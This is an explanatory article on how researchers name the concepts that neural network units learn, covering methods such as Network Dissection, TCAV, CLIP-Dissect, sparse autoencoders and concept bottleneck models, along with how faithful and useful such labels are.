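# Naming the Concepts Neural Networks Learn and Testing Whether Explanations Help Users

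## What a learned concept is and what it means to name one

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers used in those multiplications, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The finished network often works very well, but its inner workings are lists of numbers that have no names.

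Concept labelling means finding a part of a neural network that responds to a property people would recognise, such as wheels, and naming that part with a word or phrase. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A neighbouring field, explainable AI, studies how people use these names and other explanations. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme in explainable AI to develop systems that their users could understand.

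### From an input to activations

The first layer of a neural network takes the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), computes a new list and passes it to the second layer, and so on until the last layer gives the output. Each number in a layer's new list comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and in many networks replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired on an input when its activation is positive.

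Suppose a neuron in a network that sorts photographs receives one number from a neuron that responds to round outlines and another from a neuron that responds to spokes. Its weights are 0.5 and 1, and its constant is −1. A photograph of a bicycle gives 2 for round outlines and 1 for spokes, so the activation is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 1. A dinner plate gives 2 and 0, so the activation is 0. If, over thousands of photographs, the neuron activates for those with wheels and not for the others, "wheels" is a reasonable label. The concept is the property of the photographs that the neuron responds to, and the label is the word a researcher attaches to the neuron.

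In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top.

A label can name a single neuron or a combination of neurons. A layer with *d* neurons produces *d* numbers for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in a *d*-dimensional space called activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, say 0.6 times neuron A plus 0.8 times neuron B, and every input has an activation along it, just as it does for A or B. A network could represent wheels along that direction, and then the label would belong to the direction, not to A or B alone. The word "unit" covers both neurons and directions.

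Much of the field assumes that networks represent concepts as directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to a well-known result from language software that represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". They are less sure what should count as a concept. Defining it as any property that people understand would leave out properties that a network has learned but people don't understand. For now, they prefer to define a concept as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

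### Why neurons resist naming

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things and no single concept describes them. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property in common. The label "cats" would describe only part of the neuron's behaviour. Connections between polysemantic neurons are also hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a researcher has 25 possible links to disentangle in the single weight between them.

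Neurons can be polysemantic simply because the directions that represent concepts don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose wheels raise neurons A and B equally, while fur raises A and lowers B by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet A plus B depends only on wheels, and A minus B depends only on fur. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that a network has too few neurons for its concepts.

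Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found the same thing in trained networks. They took networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks and tested whether damage could impair one task but not another, and whether different damage could do the reverse. In one type of network, their index of this separation was 0.00 when they removed individual neurons, 0.37 when they rotated the axes first and then removed directions, and 0.47 when they also allowed directions that were not perpendicular.

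Superposition, a harder case, occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and reading one concept also picks up part of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five concepts in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When two neighbours are present at strength 1, measuring along the first gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from the second.

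Interference is tolerable if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number holds two concepts, with wheels pushing it up by 1 and fur pushing it down by 1. A positive value means wheels and a negative value means fur. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each concept appears independently in 1% of photographs, both appear in one photograph out of 10,000, and a readout with a ReLU step recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept. A purely linear readout never recovers more than 50%, however rare the concepts are. So when a linear method recovers a concept poorly, a researcher cannot conclude that the concept is missing.

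Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned such arrangements. Each network had to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and the researchers say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. InceptionV1 provides some suggestive evidence. In the layer after its car neuron, Olah and colleagues found the car information spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

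If the concepts lie along overlapping directions, the obvious thing to do is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to do this. Its encoder turns an activation *h* (the layer's whole list of numbers) into a longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by a direction of its own and adds up the results to rebuild *h*. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the quantity that training minimises as

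‖*h* − *b* − *Dz*‖² + λΩ(*z*),

where the columns of *D* are the directions, *b* is a constant, Ω(*z*) is a penalty for using many entries at once and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. For a bicycle against a hedge, one would hope to see an entry for wheels, an entry for leaves, perhaps one or two more, and zeros everywhere else. Each entry of *z* is a feature, the third kind of unit that can carry a label.

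The formula rewards accurate rebuilding and short lists. It has no term for finding the concepts the network works with, which Lamsiyah and colleagues treat as a separate matter. One concept can be split over several features, or a more specialised feature can absorb part of it, so the network may have registered a wheel even when the "wheels" feature is inactive. The features also have numbers instead of names, so a person or, often now, another language model has to label them.

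### Two claims in one label

The label "wheels" on a unit can mean two things. On the input side, it means that pictures of wheels activate the unit and other pictures do not. A researcher can check this by showing the network pictures and recording the unit's activation. On the output side, it means that an active unit pushes the network's answer towards wheeled things. A researcher can check this by setting the unit to zero (ablation) or forcing it to a high value (steering) and seeing how the answer changes.

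If every weight leading out of the wheel neuron were zero, the neuron would still fire on every bicycle and on no dinner plate, so its input-side label would be perfect, but ablating it would not change the network's output. If it instead had one large outgoing weight, to the category "street scene", it would be a wheel unit on the input side and a street-scene unit on the output side. Conversely, a unit that no ordinary photograph activates could still make the network output "bicycle" whenever a researcher forces its activation high.

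In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a language model feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it brings the concept of war into the model's text. Either fact alone gives a misleading description of the feature. Together they show that it promotes "war" in contexts where people speak of trade wars and bidding wars.

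*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the units in image classifiers that respond most selectively to one class of image also matter most to the network. The researchers scored each unit's selectivity from 0, for equal average activity on every class, to 1, for activity on one class only. They then ablated units and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The study tested only image classes, which are narrower than concepts in general.

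Some single units do matter a great deal. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that removing four of the 512 units in one layer of a scene classifier lowered its accuracy at deciding whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, while accuracy over all scene classes barely changed. The researchers identified the important units by measuring the effect of removing them. Together with the results of Morcos and colleagues, this suggests that a few units can account for much of a network's ability to recognize one class, and that selectivity is a poor guide to which units those are.

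Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. The usual test for whether a network represents a property is a probe, a small classifier trained to read that property from the activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probes with interventions in a vision network that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations for others no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping did change the answer, although probes could read little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model judging whether statements are true. Ablating features that only the probe relied on disrupted the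 probe but did not change the model's behaviour.

Interventions can also mislead. A network may store the same information in two places and use both, so that ablating either one alone does no harm. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that later parts of a language model partly compensate when a researcher removes an earlier part. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a unit. When an edit does have an effect, it shows what the unit can do under that edit, which may differ from what the unit ordinarily does. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that the unedited model did not use.

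### Three questions, and two ways for an explanation to be good

A label can be judged by whether it is true of the unit, whether the unit affects the output, and whether knowing the label helps the user. The label on the wheel neuron with no outgoing weights is true, but the neuron does not affect the output. Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, separating six strengths of claim. The weakest is that the activations contain some information about a concept. The strongest is that an account in terms of concepts correctly predicts what the network would do in situations that were not used to build the account.

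Even when the answer to the first two questions is yes, whether a label helps depends on what the user is trying to do. Suppose the wheel neuron strongly affects the answer "bicycle", and a user sees the label "wheels" beside each answer. The network correctly calls a bicycle a bicycle, but it also calls a wheelchair a bicycle. The label is true and the neuron matters in both cases, but the label appears beside both answers, so it doesn't help the user tell the right one from the wrong one. But the same label could help a user predict how the network will treat a photograph of a wheelchair.

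An explanation can help users without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. They imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Their performance improves even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model works.

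In that story the deception happens to be beneficial. In Jacovi and Goldberg's other example, which they call possibly the worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it, with legal consequences for the defendant.

They conclude that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Feldhus and Kopf, writing about labels for parts of language models, call human judgement essential, since the labels are ultimately for people. The two views disagree less than they seem to. Being impressed by a label does not test it, but a person can check the label "wheels", at least on the input side, by comparing it with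 the photographs that activate a unit.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and set of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. The degree of faithfulness is still difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

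## Matching parts of a network to a fixed list of concepts

The earliest automatic labelling methods start from a list of concepts that people wrote in advance. A program compares a unit with every concept on the list and keeps the best match. Researchers developed the main versions between 2017 and 2022, mostly for image classifiers, and newer methods build on them.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) needed photographs with the concepts already marked, so they merged several existing collections into one called Broden. It covers objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, each photograph has a mask, which is a map of the pixels that belong to the concept. A photograph of a bicycle, for example, has one mask for the bicycle and another for its wheels.

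The units were neurons in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Such a neuron produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, with one number for each position. The program records the neuron's map for every Broden image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of all positions exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the photograph and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which gives the neuron a mask of its own. Finally, it compares that mask with the mask of each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

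IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*Mₖ*(*x*) ∩ *L꜀*(*x*)| / Σ |*Mₖ*(*x*) ∪ *L꜀*(*x*)|

Here *Mₖ*(*x*) is the mask of neuron *k* on image *x*, *L꜀*(*x*) is the mask of concept *c*, the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images. The score is 1 if the two masks always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A concept that scores above 0.04 counts as a match, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label.

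Suppose that across the collection, a neuron's mask covers 6,000 pixels and wheels cover 10,000, with 2,000 pixels in both. The union is 6,000 + 10,000 − 2,000 = 14,000, so "wheels" scores 2,000 / 14,000, or about 0.14. Bicycles cover 40,000 pixels, of which 3,000 are in the mask, so "bicycle" scores 3,000 / 43,000, or about 0.07. Both concepts pass the cut-off. The neuron is labelled "wheels", although more of its active pixels lie on bicycles, because the score is lower for concepts with many pixels outside the mask.

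A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Two masks of the same size pass if they share only 8% of their pixels. But the neuron's mask covers just 0.5% of positions, so a concept that fills 10% of them could not score above 0.05 even if the mask lay entirely inside it. Bau and colleagues wanted to compare whole networks, and found that moving the cut-off changed the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks. The cut-off matters more to someone who wants to know what one neuron does, and a label without its score can mislead them.

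Bau and colleagues also had raters look at 15 images with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and decide whether a label described most of them. The test covered only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a label written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden having too few simple colours and textures. Some disagreements were not clearly errors, such as a neuron that people labelled "windows" and the program labelled "chequered".

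Another experiment tested whether individual neurons are worth labelling. The researchers randomly rotated the axes of a 256-neuron layer, which leaves the information in the layer unchanged, and repeated the matching. The number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, so neurons in that network lined up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions did. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer follow-up partly funded by DARPA's explainable AI programme, reached the same conclusion. A well-chosen set of directions might still match concepts better than neurons do, and rotated axes did so in the cognitive-task networks of Saha and colleagues.

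### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single word is often too narrow or too broad to describe what a neuron responds to. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the overlap score but allowed logical formulas as labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their program uses beam search because there are too many formulas to try them all. It finds the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept on the list, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

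Across the 512 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier, the average score of the best label rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron's best single-concept label was "bullring", which scored 0.05, just above Network Dissection's cut-off. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excluded football fields. The neuron responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept on the list.

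Part of that rise is automatic, since allowing longer formulas can only improve the best available match. A formula that combines unrelated concepts may score well without describing what a person would call one idea. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. One neuron in the meaningful group had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It seems to detect vertical rails, which have no entry in Broden, so a person had to supply the name.

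The same study labelled neurons in a language network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly individual words and parts of speech. One neuron followed a crude shortcut, favouring "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on the inputs that activated a given neuron. Accuracy was higher for neurons with better-matching labels in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) but lower in the language network (−0.60), because the language neurons that were easiest to describe followed shallow rules. A close match therefore doesn't mean that a neuron has learned a sensible rule.

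Both methods used only a neuron's strongest activations. To address this, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found a separate formula for each of several activation ranges. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, then replaced the human-made masks with masks from a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a concept from any list the user types in. For 512 neurons in a scene classifier, the resulting formulas matched about as well as those from human-made masks. The average overlap was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human-made masks in the highest of five activation ranges, and 0.212 and 0.219 in the lowest. The method is now much more convenient to use, but the overlap at the strongest activations is still small.

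The search could cause some poor matches, because beam search can discard a concept early that would have been useful in a longer formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest overlap. If even that overlap is low, the problem is with the list, the masks or the neuron.

### Starting from the concept

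*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Unlike the methods so far, which look for a concept to match a given neuron, TCAV starts with a concept and looks for a direction in activation space. It also measures whether that direction affects the network's output, which overlap scores do not.

The user first collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. In one of the researchers' tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. It then trains a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary in activation space between the striped examples and the random ones. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing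 towards the striped side.

Next comes the effect on the output. Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for an input *x*, and let *h* be the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a score for one class, such as "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to the concept is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = lim_(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

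The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each neuron. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class, *X*, that have a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{*x* ∈ *X* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

For a small example, take a layer with two neurons, a vector for "wheels" of *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and four photographs of bicycles.

| Photograph | Gradient of the "bicycle" score | Sensitivity with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with *v* = (0.28, 0.96) |
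|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.52 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| D | (−1, −0.5) | −1.0 | −0.76 |

With the first vector, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph C counts as much toward the score as photograph A, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. If a different set of random photographs turns the vector by about 21° (last column), photograph C's sensitivity becomes negative and the score drops to 0.5, which means no consistent effect.

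Even a meaningless set of photographs will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier that produces the vector many times, typically 500, with fresh random photographs, and used a t-test to check whether the scores differed reliably from 0.5. In the image-recognition network GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored highly for zebras in one layer, but its score failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

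To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photographs with captions written across them. The captions were reliable for some networks and unreliable for others. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the picture more than others, and the TCAV scores varied accordingly. The check covered only a few classes, but few labelling methods have been tested against a known answer.

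The researchers also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease scored fairly high for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to give that sign less weight.

The dependence on random photographs is a practical problem because a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on image, table, text and image-text models. But the TCAV score often stayed just as variable as *N* grew. They attribute this mostly to inputs like photograph C, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that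 a tiny turn of the vector can change its sign. They suggest splitting the random examples into several modest sets and averaging the scores, since the variance of an average over *s* runs falls as 1/*s*.

Averaging does not help if the vector stands for something other than its label. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed that a vector can mix its concept with a related one. A "striped" vector may also respond to red, so that a high score for stripes includes some of the effect of redness. A vector can also encode position, so that it means "stripes on the right". Vectors for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently. In a skin cancer classifier, mixing between concepts made the explanations uninterpretable, and the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a vector meant. Nicolson and colleagues still recommend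 the method if users test several layers and check how related concepts overlap.

### Matching through an image-text model

Marking pixels is slow and expensive, and Network Dissection can match only concepts that someone has marked. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for marked images by using CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to images and texts that belong together.

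CLIP-Dissect needs a set of unmarked images and a list of words. It first computes the similarity between every image and every word. It then records the neuron's average activation on each image. Lastly, it looks for the word whose similarities best match the neuron's pattern of activation. Comparing the two patterns directly worked badly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The researchers had more success with a score of the form

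score(*t*) = log *p*(*t* | *B*) − λ log *p*(*t*),

where *B* is the set of images that activate the neuron most strongly. The first term is high if CLIP considers the word *t* a good description of all those images. The second lowers the score of words that fit the top images of most neurons, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Without it, a word such as "outdoors" could win for hundreds of neurons. The best version also gave images gradually less weight the lower they ranked.

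Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for one named class, so the names a method gives these neurons can be checked. With the 1,000 class names as its list, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95% of these neurons in one network, while the direct comparison got 15.9% right. On a scene classifier, with Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used the masks. CLIP-Dissect also labelled five layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

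The hidden neurons, which are the ones that need labels, have no known correct descriptions to compare against. Oikarinen and Weng had people evaluate CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons, and on average 65.5% were counted as a good match. CLIP-Dissect doesn't consider where in the image a neuron is active, which makes it harder to detect simple local patterns. It is also weak on specialised material such as astronomical images, because CLIP is.

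### Subtracting what the contrast images share

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can have more in common than the concept it responds to. If many of the cartons in a collection have cats in them, many of a carton neuron's top images will also show cats, and a method that looks only at those images may label the neuron "cat". In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address this with contrastive examples. For each top image, they find the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average, such as one of a cat without a carton.

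Their method, CSP, works on embeddings from a CLIP-like model. If φ⁺ is the embedding of a top image and φ⁻ that of its contrast image, both of length 1, CSP computes

*u* = φ⁺ − γ(φ⁺ · φ⁻)φ⁻,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. It adds up the results for all the top images, giving more weight to those with higher activations, and chooses the label whose embedding is most similar to the total.

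Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, the first for carton and the second for cat. A cat in a carton is (0.6, 0.8) and a cat alone is (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6, so the label is "cat", which is wrong. With γ = 1, CSP subtracts 0.8 × (0, 1), which leaves (0.6, 0), so the label becomes "carton". With γ = 0.5, it subtracts half as much, which leaves (0.6, 0.4), and the label is still "carton".

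The researchers compared CSP with CLIP-Dissect and two other methods. SemanticLens is the method that CSP extends, and works without contrast images. Linear Explanations fits labels to a neuron's whole range of activations. All four chose from the same list of class names, for 200 units in each of two ordinary image classifiers and two sparse autoencoders. To test a label, the researchers had an image generator draw it, then divided the unit's average activation on those pictures by its highest activation on any probe image. The averages with full subtraction (γ = 1) were:

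| Units | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 neurons | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-101 neurons | 35.3% | 36.2% | 34.6% | 37.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, Top-K | 50.4% | 53.2% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard | 29.0% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 34.7% |

CSP came first in every row, and its lead over each rival was statistically significant across all units combined. Some margins were small, such as about one percentage point over CLIP-Dissect for ResNet-101. Contrast images also helped when a vision-language model proposed extra labels for the list. Averaged over the methods, candidates based on top images alone raised the score by 8% relative to the original list, and candidates based on both top and contrast images raised it by 10%.

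The advantage depended on the measure. Bouanani and colleagues also correlated each unit's activations on real images with another image-text model's ratings of how well the unit's label fitted each image. This correlation averaged 27.6% for Linear Explanations, 24.2% for CSP and 23.7% for CLIP-Dissect. CSP's labels seem better at describing what activates a unit most strongly than at describing its responses to other images. All these evaluations used models as judges, and the researchers did not test whether people found the labels useful.

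Subtracting too much can also produce the wrong label. One unit responded to elephants, and its contrast images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Full subtraction removed much of what elephants share with other animals, and CSP labeled the unit "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it labeled the unit "African elephant".

The same thing happened on a larger scale with skin cancer images, where the top and contrast images had an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair that similar, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original. With a list of eight diagnoses, CSP's correlation score was 12.2%, compared with 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect. After the researchers halved the subtraction and added labels GPT-5.2 had proposed from both sets of images, CSP scored 25.3% and CLIP-Dissect scored 22.9%, a difference about the size of the standard errors.

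### How much the list and the images decide

A program that must choose from a list will return a label even when no entry is right. Network Dissection's cut-off screens out the worst matches, but "bullring" passed it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, tested labels for neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier by generating pictures of each label and measuring how reliably they activated the neuron. The average rate was 45% for Network Dissection and 55–58% for CLIP-Dissect, depending on the word list. Their own method reached about 86%, partly because it discards labels that fail this test and skips neurons without a distinct response. Still, the older methods' low rates suggest that many of their labels would fail a simple check.

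As Oikarinen and Weng lengthened CLIP-Dissect's list from 3,000 common words to 20,000, its labels came closer to the true class names, and they matched almost perfectly when the list was the class names themselves. But for a hidden neuron, nobody knows beforehand which words the list should include. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose new labels in successive rounds, so the list is no longer fixed. It can still capture only one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings, and it requires language and image models that can handle the subject, which may not exist for medical or satellite images.

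The choice of images matters as much as the list. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, using two different parts of Broden. Of the 123 neurons they labelled, 60 received very different labels in the two runs. One was labelled "pool table" with the first set of images and "horse" with the second. Polysemantic neurons, which could respond to both concepts, explain few of these cases, because the label from one set usually scored below 0.04 on the other.

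TCAV had the same weakness. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each of two sets of images. The vectors separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers suspect that differences between the image sets caused this. Dogs, for instance, appeared in 12% of one set and 0.5% of the other. They recommend using images similar to those the network was trained on.

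CLIP-Dissect depends less on its images, but they still affect its accuracy. When Oikarinen and Weng switched to a collection of small photographs with different subjects, the method's accuracy on last-layer neurons fell from 95% to 46%. That collection contained no dogs, yet CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. Someone who checked those labels against the neurons' top images would have found no dogs and might well have rejected a correct label.

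## Training a network to use named concepts

Network Dissection and the methods that followed it start from a trained network, and sometimes no name on the list fits a neuron. The alternative is to choose the names first and train the network to use them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design with two stages. The first stage predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second computes the answer from those predictions alone, which makes the layer between the stages a bottleneck.

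### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues built bottleneck models for two tasks. In one, the network graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it identified 200 bird species in the 11,788 photographs of the CUB collection, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Training requires concept labels for every image, as well as the right answer.

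Let *x* be the input, *c* its true concepts and *y* the right answer. The first stage, *g*, turns *x* into predicted concepts, and the second stage, *f*, turns concepts into an answer. One loss, *L_C*, penalises wrong concepts, and another, *L_Y*, penalises wrong answers. The researchers compared three ways of combining them with an ordinary network that ignores concepts:

| Training | What it minimises | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Bird error |
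|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | *L_C*(*g*(*x*), *c*) for *g*; *L_Y*(*f*(*c*), *y*) for *f* | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | *L_C*(*g*(*x*), *c*) for *g*; then *L_Y*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) for *f* | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | *L_Y*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L_C*(*g*(*x*), *c*) for both at once | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | *L_Y* only | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts, while in sequential training it learns from the first stage's predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training also adjusts the first stage's concept predictions to improve the final answer, and λ sets how much weight the concept labels get.

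The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points. It also recovered the concepts more accurately than probes applied to an ordinary network after training. The independent and sequential models got 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong, while the probes got 9.3% wrong.

### Correcting a wrong concept

Because the second stage sees only the concepts, a user can change one and get a new answer. Suppose a network has three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and computes two totals:

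bicycle = wheels + 3 × pedals − 2 × armrests

wheelchair = wheels − pedals + 2 × armrests

In a photograph of a bicycle, a bag hides most of the pedals. The first stage gives scores of 0.9 for wheels, 0.2 for pedals and 0.4 for armrests. The bicycle total is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.7 and the wheelchair total is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.5, so the network outputs "wheelchair". A user who can see part of a pedal sets the pedal score to 1. The bicycle total becomes 3.1 and the wheelchair total becomes 0.7, so the output changes to "bicycle".

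Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when all ten were corrected, as expected, since its second stage had learned from true concepts. Corrections also helped with birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, so the results show what error-free corrections could achieve.

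One jointly trained x-ray model, with λ set to 0.01, got slightly worse when the researchers corrected it. At that setting, the concept labels had counted for very little.

### Leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information beyond the named concept. Suppose the "pedals" score is usually 0.9 for bicycles and 0.6 for children's pedal cars. Both scores correctly indicate pedals, but the second stage can use the difference to distinguish bicycles from pedal cars. If a user then corrects a pedal car's score from 0.6 to 1, the network becomes more likely to answer "bicycle".

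In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found early evidence of this by training x-ray models with only one concept each. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while predictors given the true value of the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models could do better only because their single score contained information beyond the concept.

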